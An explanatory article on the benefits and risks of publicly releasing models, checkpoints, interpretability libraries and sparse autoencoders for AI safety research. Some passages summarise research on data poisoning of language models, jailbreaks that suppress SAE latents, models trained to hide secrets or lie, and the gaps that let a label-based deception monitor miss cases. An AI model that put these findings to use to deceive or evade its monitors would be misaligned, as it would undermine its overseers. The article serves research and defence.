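# Releasing code, model weights and sparse autoencoders for AI safety research, and the risk of misuse

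## What gets released and why replication needs it: Pythia and TransformerLens

Along with their papers, AI safety researchers often publish the code they ran, the models they trained and the tools they built for looking inside those models, so that other people can repeat the work and build on it. Most of this research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Releasing this material also carries risks. People who have a copy of a model can remove its safeguards or adapt it to a harmful purpose, a good research tool may help companies build more capable models, and developers cannot recall a file once the public has downloaded it.

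The argument over how much to publish intensified in 2020, when OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in a paper but kept the model on its own servers. According to EleutherAI, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the group that July as a Discord chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. It has since become a non-profit research organisation.

### Levels of access

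A model's weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights and the code for the model's architecture together define the model, and anyone who has both can run it, alter it or train it further. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from one point during training. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing an input, so they vary with the input while the weights stay fixed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. To do this they need to record activations, which normally requires running the model from its weights.

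In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues mainly distinguish closed models from open-weight ones. Users of a closed model send text through the company's interface and get text back, but can't see how it was processed. Some companies also offer programmers an interface that returns a little more, such as the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. An open-weight model comes with the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A fully open model also includes the training data and training code. Ai2, a non-profit institute, describes releasing these as its own policy in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026).

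### What goes wrong with closed models

Closed models change, and old versions disappear. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged whether numbers were prime, and they report differences of up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. The revised write-up of that experiment, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), reports smaller gaps. On 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

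It is unclear what had changed. The first version of the experiment used only primes, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, reran it with 500 composite numbers added. They found that the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June one nearly always "composite", and concluded that both were guessing. That is hard to reconcile with a score of 84% on a balanced set. The choice of numbers probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in 5 and were easy to recognise as composite. Running the old versions on both sets would settle the question, but OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so that half of the experiment can no longer be repeated.

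Governments, as well as companies, can make a model unavailable. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes that a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fully offline in 2026.

A second difficulty is that outsiders cannot tell which part of a chatbot produced a given behavior. A chatbot combines a language model with hidden instructions, filters, an undisclosed method for picking each token from the model's probabilities, and perhaps web search or a calculator. If it does well at arithmetic, either the model or the calculator may have done the sums. If it refuses a dangerous request, training may have produced the refusal, or a filter may have caught the request before the model processed it. This difference matters a lot for safety research because someone who copies the weights does not get the filter.

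Finally, the company withholds information that some experiments need, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. Researchers can use these to test whether a model's output fits the physical world. In an example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something. A good test compares the probability of "leaves", which is odd but possible, with that of "water", which is impossible. The model may rank neither word first, so its answer doesn't provide this comparison. If a researcher asks the model to state its probabilities, the figures it gives may not match the real ones.

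Michaelov and colleagues sum up what each level of access can support as follows.

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task (existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
| Produce candidate solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
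| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal computations | No | Sometimes |

"Only in principle" means that a company could choose to remove the obstacle, for instance by keeping old versions available. The original GPT-3 service set a precedent by offering a language model without the surrounding product and giving its full output probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that is offered this way now, and of none that provides internal states.

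The strongest models are closed, and a safety researcher may care about exactly those. Michaelov and colleagues partly accept this objection, since they think closed products are the right thing to study when asking how a widely used system affects people. A single harmful output from such a product proves that the harm is possible, but it doesn't show how often the harm will recur or why it happened.

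### Pythia: when weights are not enough

The "sometimes" in the last row of the table concerns questions about training. A model's final weights don't record which text it was trained on at each point. EleutherAI, where one of the table's ten authors works, built Pythia to supply that record.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a suite of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, EleutherAI's public collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. The models trained on each version saw the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and a script reconstructs exactly which tokens each step used.

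In one of the paper's experiments, Biderman and colleagues tested whether the pronouns in training text affect how strongly a model ties occupations to one gender. They went back to a checkpoint with 21 billion tokens, or 7% of the training run, left to go. They loaded the weights and the optimizer state, which is the running record that the training algorithm keeps, and resumed training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They did this for four model sizes, and for the 1.4-billion-parameter model they also repeated it over the last 21% of training.

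The altered models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often than the originals on WinoBias, a test that pairs occupations with pronouns. The largest of the four, at 6.9 billion parameters, went from favoring the stereotyped pronoun to favoring the opposite one. General language ability dropped only slightly. Results on a second bias test were noisier, and Biderman and colleagues leave open whether the model or the test was the cause.

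The experiment works because each altered model can be compared with one whose training text differed only in the pronouns. Someone with only the final weights could train the finished model further on altered text, but that would add extra training, and there would be no matching model for comparison. Comparing two models from different developers would be even worse, because the data, its order and the training settings would all differ.

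Safety researchers have used the same property to save money. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, studied how much malicious text an attacker must add to training data to compromise a model. They trained their main models from scratch, but for follow-up experiments they resumed training a Pythia model from partway through, so they could test many variations without paying for many full training runs. They found that the number of malicious documents mattered more than their share of the data. People building defences need to know this, but attackers could also learn from it.

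*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) relies even more heavily on Pythia. It studies subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data unrelated to the trait. For example, researchers train a "teacher" model to favour dogs and have it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers starts to favour dogs too. Earlier work suggested that the two models must start from the same initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and variants from *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of 45 additional training runs at five model sizes with different random starting points.

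They counted how often a student ended up favouring the animal more than every control student did. With teacher and student made from the same model, this happened in 97% of runs, and in those runs the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. With the same initial weights but a different data order, the figures were 47% and 6.0 points. With different initial weights but the same data order, they were 16% and 1.9 points. So the effect can occur without shared initial weights, but it is far weaker. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models also tended to need long training that damaged the student's general language ability, so the effect sizes may not carry over to ordinary practice.

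Tang and colleagues also paired teachers and students from 13 checkpoints in the later part of training. They found that a model's ability to pass on a preference develops separately from its ability to pick one up, and that some checkpoints were good teachers but poor students.

They also found a mistake in the release. PolyPythias includes models that are supposed to differ only in their initial weights, but the ones EleutherAI had published all had the same initial weights. Paulo, who works at EleutherAI, retrained two of them correctly, and retrained the original for comparison. The mistake may have affected *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (August 2026), which used the same variants to study the effect of initial weights separately from data order. If it relied on the published files, its comparison did not vary the initial weights.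 Outside users would find it very hard to notice an error like this in a closed model, but here they could notice it and had the code and data to train replacements.

Even a generous release limits what others can study, because the developer chooses which checkpoints to save. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracked features of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model across training and classed 24.1% of them as peaking early and then fading. When the analysis started at step 256 instead, the share fell to 0.02%, so researchers without the earlier checkpoints would have missed the pattern.

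Pythia is also getting old, as Ai2 pointed out on 30 November 2026 when it launched Olmicro, a set of five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and a more recent architecture. Ai2 released checkpoints, code and training logs with the models.

### TransformerLens: opening the model up

A model's activations can be hard to access even with its weights, because most software for language models is built to run or train them. Neel Nanda had used an internal tool called Garcon on Anthropic's interpretability team. After leaving to do independent research, he was "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling", so he wrote TransformerLens.

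TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* demonstrates the procedure on GPT-2 Small, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One line of code loads the model, and another runs it on a text and stores all its activations. The user then writes a hook, a short function that replaces a chosen activation while the model runs, and compares the new output with the old. In the simplest example, the hook sets one attention head in the first layer to zero. (Attention heads move information between positions in the text.) The model's prediction error on a sample sentence rises from 3.999 to 5.453, so the head was helping the model predict that sentence.

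A more telling experiment uses two nearly identical sentences. In the clean one, John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the next word should be "John". In the corrupted one John does the giving, and the next word should be "Mary". The measure is the model's raw score for "John" minus its raw score for "Mary", which comes to 4.276 on the clean sentence and −2.738 on the corrupted one. Next the user runs the corrupted sentence again, but at one layer and one word position pastes in the activation from the clean run. The notebook puts the effect on a scale:

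recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

A value of zero means the swap changed nothing, and one means it fully restored the clean answer. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the model holds the information. In GPT-2 Small, it stays at the second mention of the giver's name until attention heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the end of the sentence, where the model uses it to predict the next word. These swaps require access to the model's internal activations, which a chat window doesn't provide.

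Such an experiment attracted newcomers because it runs in a web browser, on a small model, without a company's computers. The host of AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, introduced Nanda in an interview as someone producing resources to help build the field. The TransformerLens project page points beginners to a course by Callum McDougall, written in TransformerLens, with exercises and solutions. In one chapter, students replicate Redwood Research's full study of the John-and-Mary task. The page also lists research that used the library, including Connor Kissane's partial replication of a well-known paper on how models continue repeated sequences. It is hard to say how many of these people would have entered the field without TransformerLens.

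TransformerLens loaded about 40 models when Nanda wrote the notebook and now, under the maintainers Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson, loads more than 9,000. A separate library, SAELens, has taken over its functions for sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite activations in terms of a few learned directions. The growth of TransformerLens has also created a replication problem. The older interface adjusted a model's weights on loading to make them easier to interpret, but version 3 leaves them unchanged by default. The same experiment on the same model can therefore give different internal values unless the user switches on a compatibility mode, so a paper that names its model but not its software version may be harder to replicate.

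### EleutherAI's 2021 case for release

TransformerLens can only load released models, and in 2021 EleutherAI had to defend releasing its own. InfoQ (2021), a software news site, reported that Leahy posted a justification in response to concerns about misuse of the group's models, the latest of which was GPT-J. In "Why Release a Large Language Model?", EleutherAI argued that important safety research needs direct access to large trained models, because interpretability work requires access to their internals and some abilities worth studying appear only at larger scales. It wanted researchers without much money to be able to do this work before models become truly dangerous. It also argued that a model the size of GPT-3 seemed safe enough to study, since GPT-3 had been in use for some time without catastrophe.

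The work on Pythia and TransformerLens supports that claim fairly well. The argument about risk depends more on a second claim, that others would build such models anyway. EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because it revealed how simple the method was. The post cited an OpenAI estimate that the lead over replications would be about six months at best, and named six other large models, including Google's Switch Transformer and the Chinese models PanGu-α and Wudao 2.0. It also argued that if even volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, "then just about anyone can".

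EleutherAI was right that well-funded developers would build such models. Volunteers fell well short of GPT-3's size. The largest model from EleutherAI's early years, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's 175 billion.

Building a model is also different from releasing it. Biderman said in a statement to the US Senate that three of EleutherAI's models were each the largest open source language model in the world when they came out. Meta offered researchers the weights of a GPT-3-sized model, OPT-175B, only in May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper. Other developers' models were also not entirely independent of EleutherAI. Biderman and colleagues list both OPT and WuDao among the models trained on the Pile, EleutherAI's dataset, and EleutherAI says that members of its community seeded or contributed to BLOOM, another large open model of 2022. A rich company could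 have assembled its own text, so this does not show that EleutherAI made those models possible, but it does make it hard to test whether they would have appeared anyway.

The two claims are also in tension. If somebody else had been about to release an equivalent model, EleutherAI's release would have added little risk, but it would also have given researchers little help. The argument is strongest if others were building such models and keeping them closed. In that case, outside researchers gained a lot, but so did any ill-intentioned people who could not have trained a model themselves. EleutherAI's answer was that the most dangerous 1% of actors probably do more than 99% of the damage, and that those actors could get the technology regardless. It offered no data for this answer, which is the part of its case that most needs data.

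For a small model, the second claim is much stronger today than it was in 2021, because anyone can already download thousands of them. The marginal risk of a release, meaning the risk it adds to that from models already available, depends on how capable the new model is. EleutherAI set its own limit and would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might be able to do.

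## Public sparse autoencoders: Gemma Scope, OpenAI and Goodfire

Libraries such as TransformerLens let a researcher record a model's activations, but the activations are hard to read. Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, represents each token as 2,304 numbers at every layer, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few learned directions, called latents. Many latents are easier to interpret than the original numbers. For instance, one in a Google SAE is active on words related to online scams. Training SAEs for a whole model is expensive, so many outside researchers use SAEs that companies have released.

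### How an SAE works

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the SAEs that Google DeepMind built for its Gemma 2 models. Each has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the n activations at one place in the model, written x, and computes M latent values from them, where M is much larger than n:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a table of M × n learned numbers, b_enc is a list of M more, and σ turns most of the results into zeros. In Gemma Scope each latent has its own learned threshold, and σ keeps a value above the threshold and replaces anything lower with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few values that remain:

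x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so the result is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions plus a constant. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖f(x)‖₀ counts the active (nonzero) latents, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without a penalty, the SAE could reproduce the activations by using thousands of latents at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. If λ is too large, the reconstruction becomes poor. No setting is right for every purpose, so Google released several versions of each SAE with different numbers of active latents.

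SAEs are trained without labelled concepts, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each latent stands for. Usually they have a language model read the texts on which the latent is most active and write a short label. These labels can be too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a 2024 OpenAI paper by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, mentions a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored well. Researchers can also test a latent by steering, which means strengthening or weakening its direction while the model runs and seeing how the output changes.

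### What SAEs cost

An SAE with M latents, trained on activations of n dimensions, has about 2nM parameters, because its encoder and decoder tables hold n × M numbers each. For Gemma 2 2B, n is 2,304 and the largest SAEs have 1,048,576 latents, so each has about 4.8 billion parameters. That is nearly twice the model's own 2.6 billion, and each SAE covers only one layer. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 75 million parameters, but Google trained SAEs at three places in each of the model's 26 layers, so a full set contains 78 of them.

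The training data is a bigger obstacle than one would expect from these figures, because an SAE trains on activations, which take up far more space than text. The activations from 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B filled about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes in all, because keeping the activations took far fewer resources than running the model again for every new SAE. They used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

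Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs counting the different sparsity levels. It covers every layer of the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the 27B model. Google published the suite under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone reuse the files if they credit the source, whereas the Gemma 2 models themselves have Google's own, more specific licence. Lieberum and colleagues said they released the suite because a full set of SAEs was too expensive for most groups outside industry, although academics could already afford simpler methods.

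Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and training over a trillion parameters. The technical paper, also called *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), also describes transcoders for every layer. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the output of one component of a layer from that component's input, which makes it easier to follow a computation from layer to layer.

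### What researchers did with them

Most users of these suites rely on the labels, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether they should. Karne used the SAEs for Gemma 3 27B and their labels on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up latents. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert one into the other exactly, so the test could change a sentence's script without changing its words. Karne took 300 sentences, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence for each version, which made 3,600 texts.

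The latents did track meaning to some degree. Of the latents active on an English sentence or its Russian paraphrase, 39% on average were active on both, against 13% for unrelated sentences. Karne then picked latents that were active on both and had labels describing a topic, and checked them on the Serbian versions. They failed to activate on the Serbian up to four times as often as on an English rewording, and on Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as on Latin. The fourfold figure is an upper bound because Karne selected the latents for responding to English and Russian, but that selection does not favour either Serbian script. A company that monitored its chatbot with a latent labelled "deception" could therefore miss some deception in Serbian, and could not tell this from the label.

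Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used public SAEs for something closer to an audit. They trained models to keep a secret, starting from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, which both had public SAEs. One model gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another gave answers that fit the user's gender but denied knowing it. A third followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal. A smaller model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret from a question and the model's answer. In some trials it also received descriptions of the most informative latents, or the words closest to their directions. The evaluation sets had 1,000 answers each for the secret word and the gender, and 1,600 for the encoded instruction.

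The SAEs usually helped the auditor. The same information from the original models, which had no secret, mostly did not help, so the signal came from the secret itself. But a much cruder method worked better. When Cywiński and colleagues started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is", or had it write the user's next message, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and encoded-instruction secrets. In an earlier draft, the internal methods had also looked too good on the secret-word model, because training on so few examples had biased its activations towards the secret. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat data.

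### Why Google DeepMind turned away from SAE research

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team behind Gemma Scope reported trying to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The researchers compared SAE latents with a linear probe, a classifier that learns a single direction in the activations from labelled examples. They had 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples. The test examples came from different datasets than the training examples and used different jailbreaks.

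The linear probe was nearly perfect on both. A classifier using one latent could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information needed for the task.

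Smith and colleagues suggested that the SAE may have failed to learn a concept that the model has, or that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE worked properly and the probe found a useful mixture of concepts. They said this experiment alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had found similar problems, and Smith's team thought a real breakthrough should have produced clear successes by then. The team stopped prioritising fundamental SAE research and said the field had probably invested too much in it. By December, Nanda (2025) was describing, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's wider shift from trying to understand models completely to doing work it could check on practical tasks.

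Later evidence has mostly supported the change. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known true features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Smith and colleagues did find one practical use for their SAEs, which quickly exposed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. A classifier could have used those differences as a shortcut. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results for this use with simple methods.

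Google nevertheless went on to produce a much larger suite. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team acknowledges its change of priorities but says it still hopes the community will find the tools useful. McDougall and colleagues were less interested in new SAE designs than in tracing computations and debugging strange behaviour. This case for release is more modest than the one in 2024, but it is reasonable, because researchers still need public SAEs to find out where the method fails. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs from both Gemma Scope suites with those from Llama Scope, a public suite for Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-Scope, a suite for the Chinese Qwen models. The comparison was possible only because all four sets of weights are public. Even so, Qwen-Scope's documentation is incomplete, since the suite leaves out unusually large activations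 without specifying the cut-off.

The negative results also matter for assessing the risk of misuse. If a probe that takes little compute finds a harmful direction better than an SAE does, someone with bad intentions has less to gain from the SAE.

### Sharing a method and keeping the model closed

Google trained its SAEs on models that anyone could already download. OpenAI faced a different decision in June 2024, after training an SAE on GPT-4, a closed model. Gao and colleagues gave this SAE 16 million latents and trained it on 40 billion tokens. They fixed the number of active latents directly, by keeping only the largest values, and took steps to avoid dead latents, which never become active. Only 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 SAE were dead, compared with up to 90% in test runs without those steps. But replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction worsened the model's predictions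 to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) announced the release of the paper, the code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small and a website showing texts that activated particular latents, including latents from GPT-4. OpenAI did not release the weights of the GPT-4 SAE and gave no reason. The weights would have been of limited use to outsiders, because the encoder needs GPT-4's activations as input and only OpenAI could produce those. Outsiders could read the texts and judge whether a latent seemed to represent one idea, but they could not run the better test of steering GPT-4 with it. Other groups could apply the training method to their own models.

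Anthropic made a similar choice in May 2025 with a method it had developed on its closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method traces how a model arrives at an answer by producing an attribution graph, which shows which latents were active on a prompt and how strongly each influenced the others and the final word. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released a library that makes these graphs for the small open-weight models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Gemma graphs use transcoders that Google had trained for Gemma Scope.

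In August 2025 Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research, reported the results. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B first activates latents for Texas and then latents that promote the word "Austin", although it also uses shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, and EleutherAI had written its own version of the software. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the behaviours in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku, and that in many graphs the transcoders missed too much of the computation for researchers to trace the important steps.

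These replications show that the method works, within limits, on models that Anthropic did not build. They can't confirm what Anthropic reported about Haiku, because nobody outside the company can run the method on Haiku's internals. That is a large gap for a safety researcher who wants to know whether Anthropic understands its own product. But Anthropic gave outsiders most of the benefit of the method without giving anyone a copy of Claude to modify.

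### Goodfire's filter

Goodfire, an interpretability company, released SAEs for models that were already public, as Google did, but first removed some of the latents. It announced the release in January 2025 in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Each SAE covers one layer of one of Meta's Llama models, and Goodfire trained both on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A few weeks earlier, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) had said in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that Goodfire removed about 30% of the latents from the 8B SAE and 3.5% from the 70B one. Those figures include dead latents, so the number of harmful ones is unknown. Most of the harmful ones related to graphic descriptions of crime, which appear in the chat data.

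Goodfire's model card says safety researchers can request the removed latents. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, McGrath adds that the company evaluates these requests carefully.

McGrath and colleagues argued that SAEs for the leading open models of the time did not meaningfully increase risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because "the base model does not seem sufficiently capable for that". For these two models the argument is fairly strong. An SAE's directions describe what the model already computes, so steering with them cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Steering can also make the model less accurate. In a Goodfire demonstration, Llama 3.3 70B described the Andromeda Galaxy while Goodfire strengthened a latent for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.6 most of the facts were right, at 1 many were wrong, and at 1.4 all of them were wrong. This was a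 single demonstration, but it suggests that strong steering is a poor way to get accurate instructions.

The Llama weights were also already public, so anyone could train away the model's refusals, or find a steering direction from a set of contrasting examples, which takes far less compute than training an SAE. The SAE adds convenience by offering ready-made directions to people who would not know how to find them.

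But if the argument is right, the filter prevents little serious harm. A determined person could train an unfiltered SAE, since Goodfire named the layer and the dataset. The filter makes more sense as content moderation for Ember, the company's interpretability service, which ran on the same SAEs.

Filtering can make an autoencoder less useful for research. Removing a dead latent changes nothing, but removing a live one takes a term out of the decoder's sum, which changes the reconstruction on exactly the texts where that latent would have been active. Safety researchers often care most about those texts. *CRISP* (2025) needed latents that respond to harmful biological content, because it tried to make Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B forget that content. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) found that jailbreaks often work by suppressing latents that the original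 harmful request would have activated. A defence can't detect this suppression in latents that have been removed from the autoencoder.

Removing latents also makes failed experiments harder to interpret. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tried to change how Llama 3.3 70B lies in a game by steering over 100 latents from Goodfire's SAE, including some labelled "tactical deception". If turning those latents down does not reduce the lying, the model may not use them to lie, the SAE may never have learned the relevant ones, or Goodfire may have removed the relevant ones. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding hidden behaviours in models, has the same problem because one of its tools gives an auditing agent the most active latents from the Goodfire SAE, and that list leaves out any that were removed. Researchers can ask Goodfire for the full version, but then two teams may be using different SAEs,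 and anyone who wants to check the result has to ask Goodfire too.

The filter may also miss harmful latents if it relies on labels. *CRISP* describes a latent in Gemma 2 2B that was labelled as being about flowers but also activated on texts about how viruses copy their genomes. Goodfire has published the broad categories it filtered, including dangerous content and malicious behaviour, but outsiders can't tell from these how many latents it missed or removed by mistake.

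Goodfire's argument was about particular models, and it weakens as open models improve. The company later released SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* calls them the first public SAEs for any model of that scale. The claim that Llama 3.3 70B was too weak to be dangerous does not justify this release. The other half of the argument still applies, because R1's weights were already public, but it only shows that the SAEs add little to what an attacker could already do. It would fail if SAEs became clearly better than fine-tuning at bringing out abilities that a developer had tried to suppress. For now, R1's size limits both researchers and attackers. Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* notes that most independent researchers would struggle to run the model, so the company also published examples of the texts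 that activate each latent most.

The base model's weakness also doesn't limit the harm if people use the model to prepare attacks on a stronger one. McDougall and colleagues hope that Gemma Scope 2 will be used to find new jailbreaks, among other uses, because developers need to know about jailbreaks to fix them. Some jailbreaks developed on open models also work on closed ones. If an SAE for a small model helped someone find a jailbreak that worked on a closed model, the harm would depend on what the closed model could do.

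## Whether open interpretability research speeds up capabilities: H3 and Qwen-Scope

Goodfire filtered its SAEs because somebody might misuse them. Interpretability research could also do harm without misuse, if it helps companies build more capable models faster than it helps anyone make models safe. Safety researchers call this unintended help a capabilities externality. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 LessWrong post by Marius Hobbhahn and LawrenceC (a username), describes three ways interpretability research could improve capabilities. Changing a network to make it easier to interpret might also make it perform better. A finding about existing models might give someone the idea for a better design. And interpretability tools might speed up everyday development by helping engineers see sooner whether a change had worked.

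Hobbhahn and LawrenceC knew of no network that had become more capable because someone made it interpretable. But they cited two recent papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's interpretability research had motivated their new network designs. One of the designs was H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos".

### H3: from induction heads to a new architecture

Most large language models are transformers. Their central mechanism, attention, compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model (SSM) instead reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of it, called the state. At step i it updates the state x using the new input u, and computes an output y:

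x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Training determines the values of A, B, C and D. The state has a fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation no matter how long the text is. But in 2022, SSMs were clearly worse than transformers at language.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues looked for the reason in research on transformers. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had studied induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. They argued that this ability accounts for most of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training. Fu and colleagues tested two-layer models for the ability Olsson's team had described, using two small tasks. In one, the model must recall the symbol that came after a special marker. In the other,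 associative recall, it reads a string such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and must answer "2".

| Model | Recall after a marker (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (earlier SSM) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier SSM) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier SSMs could not reliably remember what followed a particular token or compare tokens that were far apart. They designed H3 to do both. An H3 layer computes three signals from its input, Q, K and V, and combines them using two SSMs:

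output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. In the example string, the inner SSM keeps the most recent tokens, so when the layer reads "2" it still has the "a" that came just before. Multiplying by V then passes the "2" to the outer SSM, which stores it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves the stored "2".

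H3 nearly closed the gap with transformers on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues compared models of about 125 million parameters by perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The earlier SSMs scored 24.9 and 24.0, H3 scored 21.0 and a transformer scored 20.6. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer with a score of 19.6. But a hybrid of Gated State Spaces with two attention layers scored 19.8, so little of that last improvement came from the H3 design. Fu and colleagues also trained H3 hybrids of up to 2.7 billion parameters on the Pile, which generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

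It is unclear how much of this depended on Anthropic's research. Associative recall was an older test, and the earlier SSMs did poorly on it too, so Fu and colleagues might have found the weakness anyway.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), another forum post, treated H3 as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Its author doubted that H3 would ever lead the field but thought it showed that understanding models better also helps people improve them. LawrenceC replied that no advance credited to interpretability had yet lasted as models grew larger, but conceded that one lasting success could matter a great deal, so a run of failures is weak evidence of safety.

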